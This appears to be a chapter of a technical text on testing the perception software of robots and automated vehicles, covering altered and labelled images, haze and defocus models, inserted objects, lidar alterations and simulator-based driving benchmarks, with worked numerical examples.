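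The number of values alone does not explain why the method fails on images. Robot messages can be large too. A map of 2,000 by 2,000 cells has four million entries, more than four times as many values as the image, and testers alter maps without much difficulty.

The search that Vernaza and colleagues developed for message fields is efficient when few fields are relevant, but many pixels in an image may matter. Suppose haze over the whole picture makes the detector miss a pedestrian. To find the pixels responsible, the tester restores half of them, then half of the rest, and so on. The search may end with 3,000 pixels that each contribute a little, and a developer can do nothing with such a list. Byun, in a thesis on testing networks like this detector, calls their inputs unstructured as well as high-dimensional. The field `forward_speed` means the same in every message, whereas a given pixel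 in row 240 may show a coat in one picture and a wall in the next.

Describing a picture by its scene rather than its pixels can drastically reduce the number of values to vary. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) treats the space of all 1242 × 375 colour images as intractable. Its example varies only three numbers: the sideways position of a car, its distance and the contrast of the picture. A planner request has more fields than that. The number of values is therefore much less of an obstacle for a tester who changes the scene than for one who changes pixels.

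Changing a single value is more likely to matter with a simple laser scanner than with a large lidar. If a scan contains 360 distances and the tester changes the one straight ahead from 4 metres to 0.3, the scan shows something directly in front of the robot. A large lidar may measure more than 100,000 points per turn, and software often discards isolated points as noise, so changing one point has little effect.

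### Images that show no scene

Filling an image with random bytes produces coloured static. According to Kang and colleagues, only a minuscule fraction of all possible images shows anything meaningful, and nobody can say exactly which ones. Even among small greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, hardly any look like a handwritten digit.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels the system is supposed to use. A picture of a car is therefore an invalid input for a program that classifies animals. An ordinary function can check its arguments and reject invalid ones, but the animal classifier accepts any picture of the right dimensions and returns the name of an animal. Kang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network classified an image resembling noise as a cheetah with high confidence. Any other animal label would have been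 just as wrong, because the image did not show an animal.

Robustness testing deliberately uses invalid inputs, but a requirement such as a speed limit still applies when the speed is NaN. A camera image of random pixels has a comparable requirement only if someone has written one. For instance, the designers may require the robot to report a camera as unusable when it sends black, frozen or random images. Random bytes are then a good test, and a failure means the robot has violated that requirement. The test still doesn't measure how well the detector finds people.

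Validity is also hard to check automatically. A simple comparison, like the one for array sizes, cannot establish that a picture shows a street. Researchers have instead trained networks to reproduce valid pictures, assuming they will reproduce invalid ones badly. Riccio and Tonella applied two of these validators to the output of five test generators and also asked 220 people to judge images. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human judgements 78% of the time. They performed worse on detailed pictures, so they would probably be less reliable for street scenes than for digits.

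A picture of a pedestrian hovering two metres above the road is easy to label, but no camera will ever record it. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) warn in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* that a failure on such a picture is probably a false alarm. When a message value is implausible, a tester can look for outer inputs that produce it, but no outer input can produce a hovering pedestrian.

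### Knowing who is in the picture

The detector's output for one image might be:

```
box 1: left = 312, top = 140, width = 40, height = 100, strength = 0.87
```

A tester can write invariants for an object detector's output. Each box must lie inside the image, each confidence score must be between 0 and 1, and the output must arrive within a tenth of a second. These invariants don't catch missed or false detections, because an empty list satisfies all of them, and so can a box drawn around a letterbox.

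To judge the answer, the tester needs to know where the people are. Woodlief and colleagues therefore define a test of a perception system as a pair of sensor data and their correct interpretation. Producing the interpretation can take a long time. In one driving data set they cite, people spent more than 90 minutes on average labelling each image. At that rate, 3,000 images take 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person, whereas the grid planner got through 3,000 requests in 17 minutes. Those labels mark what every pixel shows. Drawing boxes around people should be much quicker, but somebody still has to look at each image.

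Even with the correct box, the tester has to decide how close is close enough. Dreossi and colleagues use a common measure, intersection over union:

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box passes if the tester requires an IoU of 0.5 but fails if the tester requires 0.7. Testing against a speed limit involves no such choice once the limit is set.

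Written requirements are little help here. Koopman and Wagner point out that in machine learning the training data take the place of requirements. No document specifies what a person looks like, and if the training pictures include no one in a wheelchair, the omission may go unnoticed until the detector fails.

A tester also cannot label one picture and assume that every slightly altered copy has the same label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that distance in pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look.

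The paper calls a change safe if the correct label stays the same and unsafe if the correct label changes. Slightly darkening the street picture is safe because the pedestrian is still there, even though all 307,200 pixels change. Painting over the pedestrian changes only about 1% of the pixels, but it is unsafe because the correct label becomes "nobody there".

The oracle is lacking because labeling sensor data takes work, but a tester who builds the scene already has the labels. Chur and colleagues observe that robot testers often rely on prepared scenarios, models or general properties, which also supply the correct answers. If the tester has put a dummy at a known spot in front of the robot, nobody has to search the image for it.

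### Why one miss is not yet a defect

A planner that hangs even once has a bug, but a detector that misses one person in a thousand pictures may still be excellent. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) identifies this as a conflict with conventional testing, which does not allow a system to count as correct when many cases fail.

Suppose the developers accept a detector that misses 5% of the people in a certain kind of picture. In 100 such pictures with one person each, it will miss five people on average, but it will miss eight or more about 13% of the time. Eight misses are therefore weak evidence that the detector is worse than agreed. Twelve or more would be good evidence, because a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss that many in only about one in 230 such samples.

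Motion planners that use random numbers also need this kind of statistics. Such a planner may succeed when the tester repeats a failed request, whereas many detectors produce the same output for the same image every time, so their misses are easy to reproduce. Correcting an individual miss is hard because retraining the network on one image can change its output for others.

The NREC group ran into this problem when it turned to perception. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested several person detectors on altered pictures and found cases where barely perceptible changes made performance collapse. A detector gives each detection a strength, and the robot ignores detections below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms. The group's blog post about the paper, also titled *Putting image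 manipulations in context* (2018), gives the rate of false alarms the robot would have to tolerate to still detect a particular labelled person.

In the pictures most affected by moderate blur or haze, the false-alarm rate that had to be accepted to detect the person rose by three to five orders of magnitude. A rate of one false alarm per 1,000 pictures before the change would become between one and 100 per picture, and the robot could hardly drive. These were the worst examples for one detector, so they don't show the effect on a typical picture. The measure also requires someone to have labelled the person.

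In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) likewise count an altered picture as a bug only if performance on it is significantly worse than on the original. Both groups replace a fixed limit with a comparison, but someone still has to choose how large a drop counts as a bug.

Finding the cause of a miss is also harder to automate with the diagnosis tools described earlier, which search for a short condition on fields, such as "the mode is 2 and the speed is negative". No short condition on pixel values describes a missed pedestrian, but a condition on the scene sometimes does. For example, Dreossi and colleagues found that one network had a blind spot for cars at a certain position on the right of the road. A cluster of misses like that is a defect in the ordinary sense, even if the overall error rate is acceptable.

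An average miss rate can hide clusters of consecutive misses. At ten pictures a second, a robot driving at 1.2 metres per second covers only 12 centimetres during one missed picture. But successive pictures look much alike, so a detector that misses a person in a dark coat once may well miss the same person for a whole second. If misses were independent and occurred 5% of the time, ten in a row would practically never happen.

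### What a collision check can catch

Testers can avoid many of these difficulties by testing the whole robot. A run fails if the robot drives into a simulated person, whatever the detector reported. "No collision" is an invariant, like a speed limit, and it applies to every camera image. Misses that make no difference, such as failing to detect a person on the far side of the street, don't count as failures. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) cites three earlier studies as evidence that testing perception alone does not adequately reveal failures of the whole system.

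System-level invariants catch perception errors only if the monitor has people's actual positions. A simulator can provide these, but on a real robot the monitor may have only the robot's own messages. Those are enough to check a speed limit, because the wheel sensors measure speed independently of the detector, but they are useless for a rule such as "stay at least 0.5 metres from every detected person". If the detector misses someone, that person is also missing from the monitor's data, so the robot can hit them without breaking the rule.

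A simulator's pictures differ from real ones. Woodlief and colleagues note that failures may be specific to the simulation, so developers often repeat the tests in the physical world. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) questions whether the usual division of simulated drives into safe and unsafe is a meaningful measure of safety.

A collision alone does not show which component was at fault. The detector may have missed the person, the planner may have failed to account for a correct detection, or the brakes may have responded too late. In the Apollo collision described earlier, late detection and gentle braking both contributed. A tester who logs the true positions, the detector's boxes and the planned path can often tell these cases apart by first checking whether the boxes include the person.

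A collision check also doesn't distinguish near misses from safe runs, and it needs many runs to find rare errors. Suppose the detector stops detecting a crossing pedestrian for long enough to cause a collision in one run out of 10,000. At five minutes per run, a tester with one simulator would wait about 35 days on average for the first failure.

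## Adapting the method to perception

Robustness testing works on camera images if the tester starts from a real picture that somebody has already labelled and alters it in a way that leaves the label true. For example, a person in a street picture is still there after the tester adds light haze. If the detector found the person in the original picture but misses them in the hazy one, the tester knows, without looking at the hazy picture, that the detector made a mistake.

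This is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs for related inputs should compare, with the advantage that the label also gives the correct answer. For a detector f, a picture x with label y and an alteration T, the tester compares two scores:

before = score(f(x), y)

after = score(f(T(x)), y)

The change removes some of the obstacles described in the previous section and leaves others.

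| Obstacle | With altered, labelled pictures |
|---|---|
| An image has too many values to vary | Removed: the tester varies one or two numbers, such as the density of the haze |
| Most arbitrary images show no scene | Mostly removed: the picture starts out real, but a strong alteration can ruin it |
| Nobody knows the right answer for a new image | Removed while the label stays true, but somebody has to label the originals |
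| One miss is not yet a defect | Remains |

Altering labelled pictures greatly reduces the labelling work per query. With 30 alterations at five strengths each, 3,000 labelled pictures give 450,000 queries. A detector that processes 30 images a second finishes them in about four hours.

The comparison also helps a little with the last obstacle, because the same people appear in both versions of each picture. Suppose haze makes a detector lose 60 people it had found and find 10 it had missed. If haze made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a billion tests. Eight losses against three gains would be weak evidence, since chance produces at least eight losses among 11 changes about 11% of the time. Pictures from the same video are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The figures also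 don't determine how many losses are acceptable.

To replace the dictionary of exceptional values, the tester can start with a list of things that go wrong with cameras. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for testing image software, lists such conditions with their causes and likely effects. Poor light, a high sensitivity setting or an overheated sensor produces noise. Dirt or raindrops on the lens hide or blur parts of the picture. Developers find it harder to dismiss an alteration taken from such a list than one that only a computer could produce.

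### The 2018 person-detection study

The NREC group was early in applying this idea to robots. Its study of person detectors, *Putting image manipulations in context*, used a range of common degradations and two new alterations, haze and defocus, that accounted for the distance to each part of the scene.

The researchers obtained the distances from stereo images, which two cameras record side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly shifts. With focal length F in pixels, a distance B between the cameras and a shift of s pixels, the distance to the object is:

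d = F × B / s

If F is 800 pixels and B is 0.2 metres, a shift of 32 pixels means a distance of 5 metres, and a shift of 4 pixels means 40 metres.

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi and Tabor, 2017) had already presented labelled stereo video of people in orange and apple orchards, recorded from a tractor and a pickup truck. Its benchmark contains 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without people, which are useful for counting false alarms. Orchards are hard for a detector because leaves hide parts of people and workers are often not standing upright.

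### Haze and defocus at different distances

Haze weakens the light that comes from an object and adds scattered light of its own. The usual formula for the brightness of a pixel is:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and d is the distance to the object. β sets the density of the haze, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

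Take a pixel on a dark coat with J = 60, in haze with A = 220 and β = 0.05 per metre. If the person is 5 metres away, t = exp(−0.25) = 0.78 and the pixel becomes:

I = 60 × 0.78 + 220 × 0.22 = 95

At 40 metres, t = exp(−2) = 0.135, and the same coat becomes:

I = 60 × 0.135 + 220 × 0.865 = 198

A detector depends on contrast, which haze multiplies by t. If the hedge behind the person is about as far away and has a brightness of 100 in clear air, the difference in brightness between coat and hedge shrinks from 40 to 31 at 5 metres and to about 5 at 40 metres.

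Without distances, a tester can only apply the same t everywhere. With t = 0.5, the coat gets a brightness of 140 at either distance. This is unrealistic, because real haze hides the distant person long before the near one. Stereo distances are inexact, though. An error of one pixel in the shift turns 5 metres into roughly 4.8 or 5.2, but 40 metres into 32 or 53. The hazy coat at 40 metres could therefore come out anywhere from 188 to 209.

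Defocus depends on distance in another way. A lens is sharp at one distance and spreads every point nearer or farther into a small disc. For objects much farther away than the focal length, the width of the disc in pixels is roughly:

width = a × F × |1/d − 1/d₀|

Here a is the diameter of the lens opening in metres and d₀ is the distance at which the lens is sharp. If a is 0.01 metres, F is 800 pixels and the lens is focused at 1 metre, a person at 1 metre stays sharp, while the discs are 4 pixels wide for a person at 2 metres and 7.2 pixels wide for a person at 10 metres. An ordinary blur filter would blur all three people equally.

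In some cases, the researchers could predict a detector's robustness to these alterations without the distance data. That would help a tester who has only single-camera images, though it also makes the stereo data less necessary than one would expect from the physics.

### Expressing a miss as a rate of false alarms

Suppose haze lowers the strength of a detection from 0.87 to 0.20. This drop is hard to interpret because 0.20 may be a fairly good value for one detector and meaningless for another. The 2018 study therefore converts each strength into the false-alarm rate described in the previous section.

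To do this, the tester sets the detector's threshold to the strength in question and counts the false boxes at that threshold over many pictures. For example:

| Picture | Strength of the correct box | False boxes at that threshold, in 10,000 pictures | False alarms per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 10 | 0.001 |
| With haze | 0.20 | 12,000 | 1.2 |

In this invented case, the rate rises by a factor of 1,200. The "known wrong behaviour" is a steep rise in the rate that must be accepted to detect a person whom the detector had previously found at a low rate.

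The study's worst examples, with rises of three to five orders of magnitude, involve a detector called MS-CNN. No attacker designed the haze and blur that caused them, so a slightly dirty lens or a damp morning might have the same effect.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. MS-CNN dates from 2016, and its failures are a poor guide to those of a detector that a robot builder would choose today. The test is less dated than the detectors, because it needs only boxes with strengths, which newer detectors also produce. The group returned to the subject in a journal article, *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021).

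### How strong an alteration may be

With enough haze, the label is no longer a fair basis for judging the detector. If β is 0.2 in the earlier example, t at 40 metres is about 0.0003, and both coat and hedge round to a brightness of 220. The person is still there, but the coat and hedge are indistinguishable in the image, so counting this as a miss penalises the detector for lacking information that the image didn't contain.

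The crudest way to limit image alterations is to judge them by eye. For *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, the researchers increased each alteration until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This is quick and rules out the most extreme alterations. However, someone can recognize a street in an image and still be unable to see a small pedestrian there, so the limit may be too high for the objects that matter most.

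In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) propose a more principled limit, requiring a detector to tolerate any change that would not alter what a human perceives. Each requirement specifies an alteration, a range of strengths, the outputs that must stay the same, and those that must change with the picture. For instance, if the tester shifts the picture 20 pixels to the right, the box must also move 20 pixels to the right, but its size and the label "person" must not change.

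The proposal treats invisible changes separately from visible ones. If people cannot see a change, the label necessarily still applies. For each type of visible change, such as moderate haze, the tester has to argue that people would still recognise the object.

To find the limit, a tester tries different strengths of a change and asks at each one whether a human would notice the change or still recognise the object. Volunteers could judge this, but the paper's example uses an image quality metric, a formula based on research into human vision. For one street picture, random noise was invisible up to a variance of 0.067, according to the metric. Hu and colleagues then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 and ran the object detector YOLO v4. It labelled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had missed in the original.

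That upper limit is hard to believe. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it commonly does in image software, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26, or about 66 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. Most people would see noise that strong at once. The noise in the YOLO example has a standard deviation of only about eight steps, so that failure still counts even if the limit is wrong. But a metric used in place of human judgment needs to be checked against the judgments of real viewers.

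The proposed rule forbids new detections in the altered picture, so if the detector finds a real car that it missed in the original, that counts as a violation. This happens because the test compares the detector's output with its own earlier output. A tester with a labelled picture would count the sign as an error and the car as an improvement.

Human performance is also a minimum, not a full safety requirement. In fog so thick that nobody could see a pedestrian, a missed detection may be acceptable, but the delivery robot still must not run the pedestrian over. The tester then needs a different rule, such as requiring the robot to slow down or report that the camera is unusable.

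### Inserting cars and people

Adding haze or blur to an image doesn't change what is in the scene, so it can test how a system handles a pedestrian stepping in front of a bus only if someone has already photographed that. Woodlief and colleagues' method, semantic image fuzzing, changes the contents of the scene and corrects the label at the same time. For example, when the tool pastes a car into an image, it also marks the car's pixels as "car" in the label.

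The tool takes its cars and people from other labelled pictures in the same collection. To add a car, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a picture that contains a road.
2. It picks an unobstructed car from another picture, at least 100 pixels long on its longer side. For a person, 50 pixels are enough.
3. It checks that the vanishing points, where parallel lines such as the road's edges seem to meet, lie in the same quarter of both pictures.
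4. It checks that the lower left corner of the car's bounding box would be on the road.
5. It checks that the median brightness of the car and of the area it would cover differ by no more than five steps.
6. It pastes the car at the same pixel position it had in its original picture, and updates the label.

Keeping the car in the same position preserves its apparent size, as long as the two cameras and views are similar. A simpler alteration changes a car's colour but not its label.

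Removing an object is much harder, because the tool has to generate what was behind it. Woodlief and colleagues tried this with a program that fills in missing parts of pictures. The car disappeared, but distortions and odd lighting remained where it had been, and nobody knew the correct label for the generated pixels. They therefore left removal out of the experiment.

The experiment started from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street pictures. Woodlief and colleagues discarded 42 of its 3,475 pictures because the best system already did poorly on them. They made 150,000 tests from the rest, a third with an added car, a third with an added person and a third with a recoloured car. They ran five systems that assign every pixel to a class such as "road" or "person". A test counted as an inconsistency if the share of correctly classified pixels fell by at least one percentage point from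 the original picture.

The five systems produced 1,210 inconsistencies, about one in 620 runs. Added cars caused 877 of them, added people 280 and new colours 53. In one case, a person pasted in front of a bus made a system classify the bus as a train. In another, a pasted car partly covered a truck, and the system labelled parts of the truck as a building. The share of correct pixels fell by 23.3 points. The two systems with the highest average scores on the Cityscapes benchmark had the most inconsistencies, 211 and 477.

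The tool caused many of the failures. The three researchers inspected every picture with a drop of at least five points and a tenth of those with smaller drops. They rejected a picture if any of them considered it unrealistic. Typical faults were a car pasted over a pedestrian, wrong perspective and sunlight from the wrong side.

| System | Rejected, drop of 1 to 5 points | Rejected, drop of 5 to 10 points | Rejected, drop of 10 points or more |
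|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | No cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | No cases |

Larger drops were more often false alarms, except with SDCNet. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers look at the largest drops first, but developers would then also see many of the worst pictures first. Rejecting a picture takes a few seconds, though, and making one takes about 0.6 seconds or less, while labelling 150,000 new pictures by hand at 90 minutes each would take 225,000 hours.

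A more serious weakness of the one-point limit is that a system could miss a pedestrian completely without the test recording a failure. A Cityscapes picture has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so one percentage point is about 21,000 pixels, and a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers at most 4,000. A few misjudged patches of a large truck, however, would count as a failure. For a robot that must not hit people, a better rule would be to check the inserted person's pixels and report a failure if the system assigns most of them to another class.

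### Altered pictures while the car is driving

Errors in single pictures matter only if they change what the vehicle does. The 2025 benchmark by Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco therefore applied image alterations both to stored pictures and to the live camera images of a simulated car. The researchers collected 38 types from the literature and kept 32. They dropped rotations and reflections, for instance, because an upside-down road has no correct steering command, and pictures restyled by generative models because these looked too unrealistic.

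The stored pictures came from Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated street scenes, and the system under test was SegFormer, a network that classifies every pixel. The score was intersection over union, computed for each class and then averaged. For the driving tests, the researchers trained DAVE-2, a network that turns a road picture directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each alteration was applied at five strengths, giving 50 drives per alteration in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds, so detecting failures required no labelled pictures.

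Altering live images also takes time, and the delay can itself cause failures. At 30 images a second, the tool has 33.3 milliseconds for each. The researchers left out one type of blur that took 95.6 milliseconds, because the delay alone might have made the car crash.

Without alterations, SegFormer scored 0.66 and DAVE-2 completed every drive. These are some of the results with alterations, averaged over the five strengths:

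| Alteration | SegFormer's score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending parts of the picture | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Swapped, inverted or averaged colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

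Scattered pixels badly damaged SegFormer's labels but hardly affected DAVE-2's driving, while snow did the reverse in Udacity. This table cannot show whether tests on single pictures predict driving badly, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks. A fair comparison would measure DAVE-2's steering errors on altered stored pictures and then have it drive with the same alterations.

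The table shows that one simulator is not enough. Snow stopped 70% of the drives in Udacity and 4% in Donkey Car. The researchers think this is probably because Udacity simulates wheel friction, whereas Donkey Car moves the car directly according to its commands. They also trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, which may explain part of the difference.

A car can complete a drive and still drive poorly. Zigzag lines caused no failures in either simulator, but they made the car in Udacity wobble about six times as much as it did on unaltered images. The researchers conclude that all their alterations expose failures, which is true of the zigzags only if wobbling counts as a failure. It might count for a passenger, but someone would have to set a limit on how much wobbling is acceptable.

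The benchmark also tested whether training on altered pictures can help repair a network. After this further training, SegFormer's score in simulated rain, a condition that the alterations did not copy exactly, rose from 0.385 to 0.650. The share of test roads that DAVE-2 completed in fog rose from 14% to 57%. The paper reports an even larger gain under a dark sky, from 5% to 85%, but it lists only seven failures on about 15 roads before the training, so the 5% should probably be 50%.

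The training used new scenes and roads as well as alterations, and the researchers did not train a version on the new scenes and roads alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on more roads. DAVE-2's success rate without bad weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, which fits that explanation. The retrained car wobbled more than before in most conditions.

### Lidar

Lidar data need different alterations, but the labels work in much the same way. The label is usually a 3D box, and the known wrong behaviour is losing or misplacing that box after a change that did not move the person. *A Comparative Study of 3D Person Detection* (Tamim, Matic-Flierl and Roscher, 2026) compares detectors that use a camera, a lidar or both, including their robustness to corrupted sensor data. The study covers indoor and outdoor scenes, which makes it more relevant to a delivery robot than most work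 on cars.

Haze weakens lidar light twice, because the light travels to the object and back. If the haze weakens laser light as much as visible light, the share that survives is exp(−2·β·d). With β = 0.05, that is 61% at 5 metres and 1.8% at 40 metres. A realistic alteration would therefore delete many distant points and few near ones.

Inserting an object is in one respect easier than in a picture, because the data already contain distances. A laser beam stops at the first solid thing it meets. For each beam, the tester can compute:

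new distance = the smaller of the old distance and the distance to the inserted object

If a lidar beam hits a wall at 12 metres and the tester inserts a person in its path at 8 metres, the reading becomes 8 metres. A tool that added points for the person but kept the wall points behind them would produce a scan that no real lidar could record. Woodlief and colleagues expect their method to work on lidar data but have not tested this.

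Setting a limit by human performance is harder for point clouds, since people don't normally see the world that way. Counting the points left on the labelled object may be more useful. Suppose a scan has 320 points on a person at 10 metres and 20 on a person at 40 metres. If the tester deletes 90% of all points at random, about 32 remain on the near person and two on the distant one. It would be fair to fail the software for missing the near person but not the distant one, since two points could come from a branch.

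Tests of a detector that combines a camera and a lidar need to alter both sensors' data consistently. Adding dense haze to the camera image while leaving the lidar scan clear is a reasonable imitation of a fogged lens, but it doesn't test how the robot copes with fog, which would affect both sensors.

### Generated scenes and robots that follow instructions

A tester can also write the label first, for example a map that marks each pixel as road, car or person, and use a generative model to produce a matching picture. This avoids altering an existing picture in ways that might invalidate its label. The known wrong behaviour is then a disagreement between the detector and the map. Woodlief and colleagues considered this approach in 2022 and found that the available models left some regions of the picture undetermined. Image models have improved a great deal since then, but they can still omit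 something marked on the map, such as a small pedestrian. The test would then record an error when the detector correctly reports an empty road.

Models that restyle an existing picture, for instance from day to night, carry a similar risk, because they may change objects as well as the lighting. A tester can check for this by asking people to mark the pedestrians in a random sample of the restyled pictures. If a pedestrian has disappeared from 3% of them, that may explain why a detector misses 3% more people in the night versions.

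For robots that take a camera picture and a written instruction, the tester compares task outcomes. Suppose a robot arm puts the Pepsi can in the basket when the picture is clear but fails when the tester adds light blur. The instruction and the can's position have not changed, so the arm should still succeed. A simulator can check where the can ended up, using the kind of task checks that MANGO's language models write. Such robots may behave differently between attempts, so the tester has to repeat the clear and blurred versions and compare their success rates.

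The instruction also affects which alterations are valid. Swapping red and blue in the picture is harmless if the task is to pick up any can. If the arm has to choose between a blue Pepsi can and a red Coca-Cola can, the swap may make the wrong can look right, so picking it no longer proves a fault.

A vision-language model that answers questions about a road scene is harder to judge. "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" has a yes-or-no answer that should stay the same in light haze. But two correct paragraph-long descriptions of the scene can use entirely different words, so a person or another model has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Either judge can be wrong, so it is safer to ask questions with short answers that are already in the label.
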